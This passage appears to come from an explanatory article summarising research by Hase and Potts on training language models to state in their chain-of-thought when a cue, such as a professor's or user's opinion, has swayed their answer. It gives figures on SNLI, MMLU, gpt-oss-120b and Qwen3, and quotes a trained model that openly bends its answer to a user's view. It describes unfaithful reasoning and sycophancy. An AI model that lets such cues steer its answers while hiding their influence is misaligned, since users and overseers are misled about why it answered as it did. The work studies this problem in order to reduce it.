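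*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) applied the idea to full sentences and much larger models by training the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Hase and Potts added a cue to a question, such as the claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and had a simulator read the reasoning and predict what the model would answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning to say that the cue had influenced it. It had up to ten attempts to produce a version that led the simulator to the correct prediction, and was then trained on that version.

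On a version of SNLI with only two labels, entailed and not entailed, the simulator initially recognised only 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. After training, it recognised 87% and wrongly flagged under 3% of the other cases. A second simulator that saw the answer but not the reasoning did not improve similarly, so the gain came from the reasoning. Cheah and colleagues' study, in which a model could disclose opinions just by matching them to its answers, lacked this comparison.

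The trained model's reasoning is also more explicit about the cue's influence than the statement "The colleague's answer of C is correct." In one case, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's donut, and the prompt adds that the user thinks it wasn't. The trained model first argued that it was wrong, as it would have concluded without the cue, and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

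Hase and Potts compared rewriting with reinforcement learning alone on MMLU, a set of exam questions, using the same reward for both. They scored each method by the geometric mean of the share of influential cues recognised and the share of harmless cues correctly dismissed. On kinds of cue not used in training, rewriting scored 81% and reinforcement learning about 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, whereas it shortened explanations in the study by Cheah and colleagues. Changes in length evidently depend on what the reward penalises. The result also shows that disclosure doesn't require reinforcement learning if the training examples are themselves disclosures.

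Before training, Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters both scored 35% on disclosing new kinds of cue. After training, the larger model scored 70% and the smaller one 61%. This suggests that Cheah and colleagues' experiments, which used models of up to 8 billion parameters, may understate what training can achieve.

The gains were narrow, however. For cues that argue against an answer instead of for one, the score rose only from 53% to 57%, which Hase and Potts link to language models' trouble with negation. They also trained the model on related questions instead of cues. On SNLI, reading the reasoning improved the simulator's accuracy by 1.5 points before this training and by 2.4 points afterwards. Training on one kind of change did not carry over to the other. A model may therefore learn to disclose the influence of a professor's opinion but not that of a word in the original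 sentence pair, such as "empty-handed".
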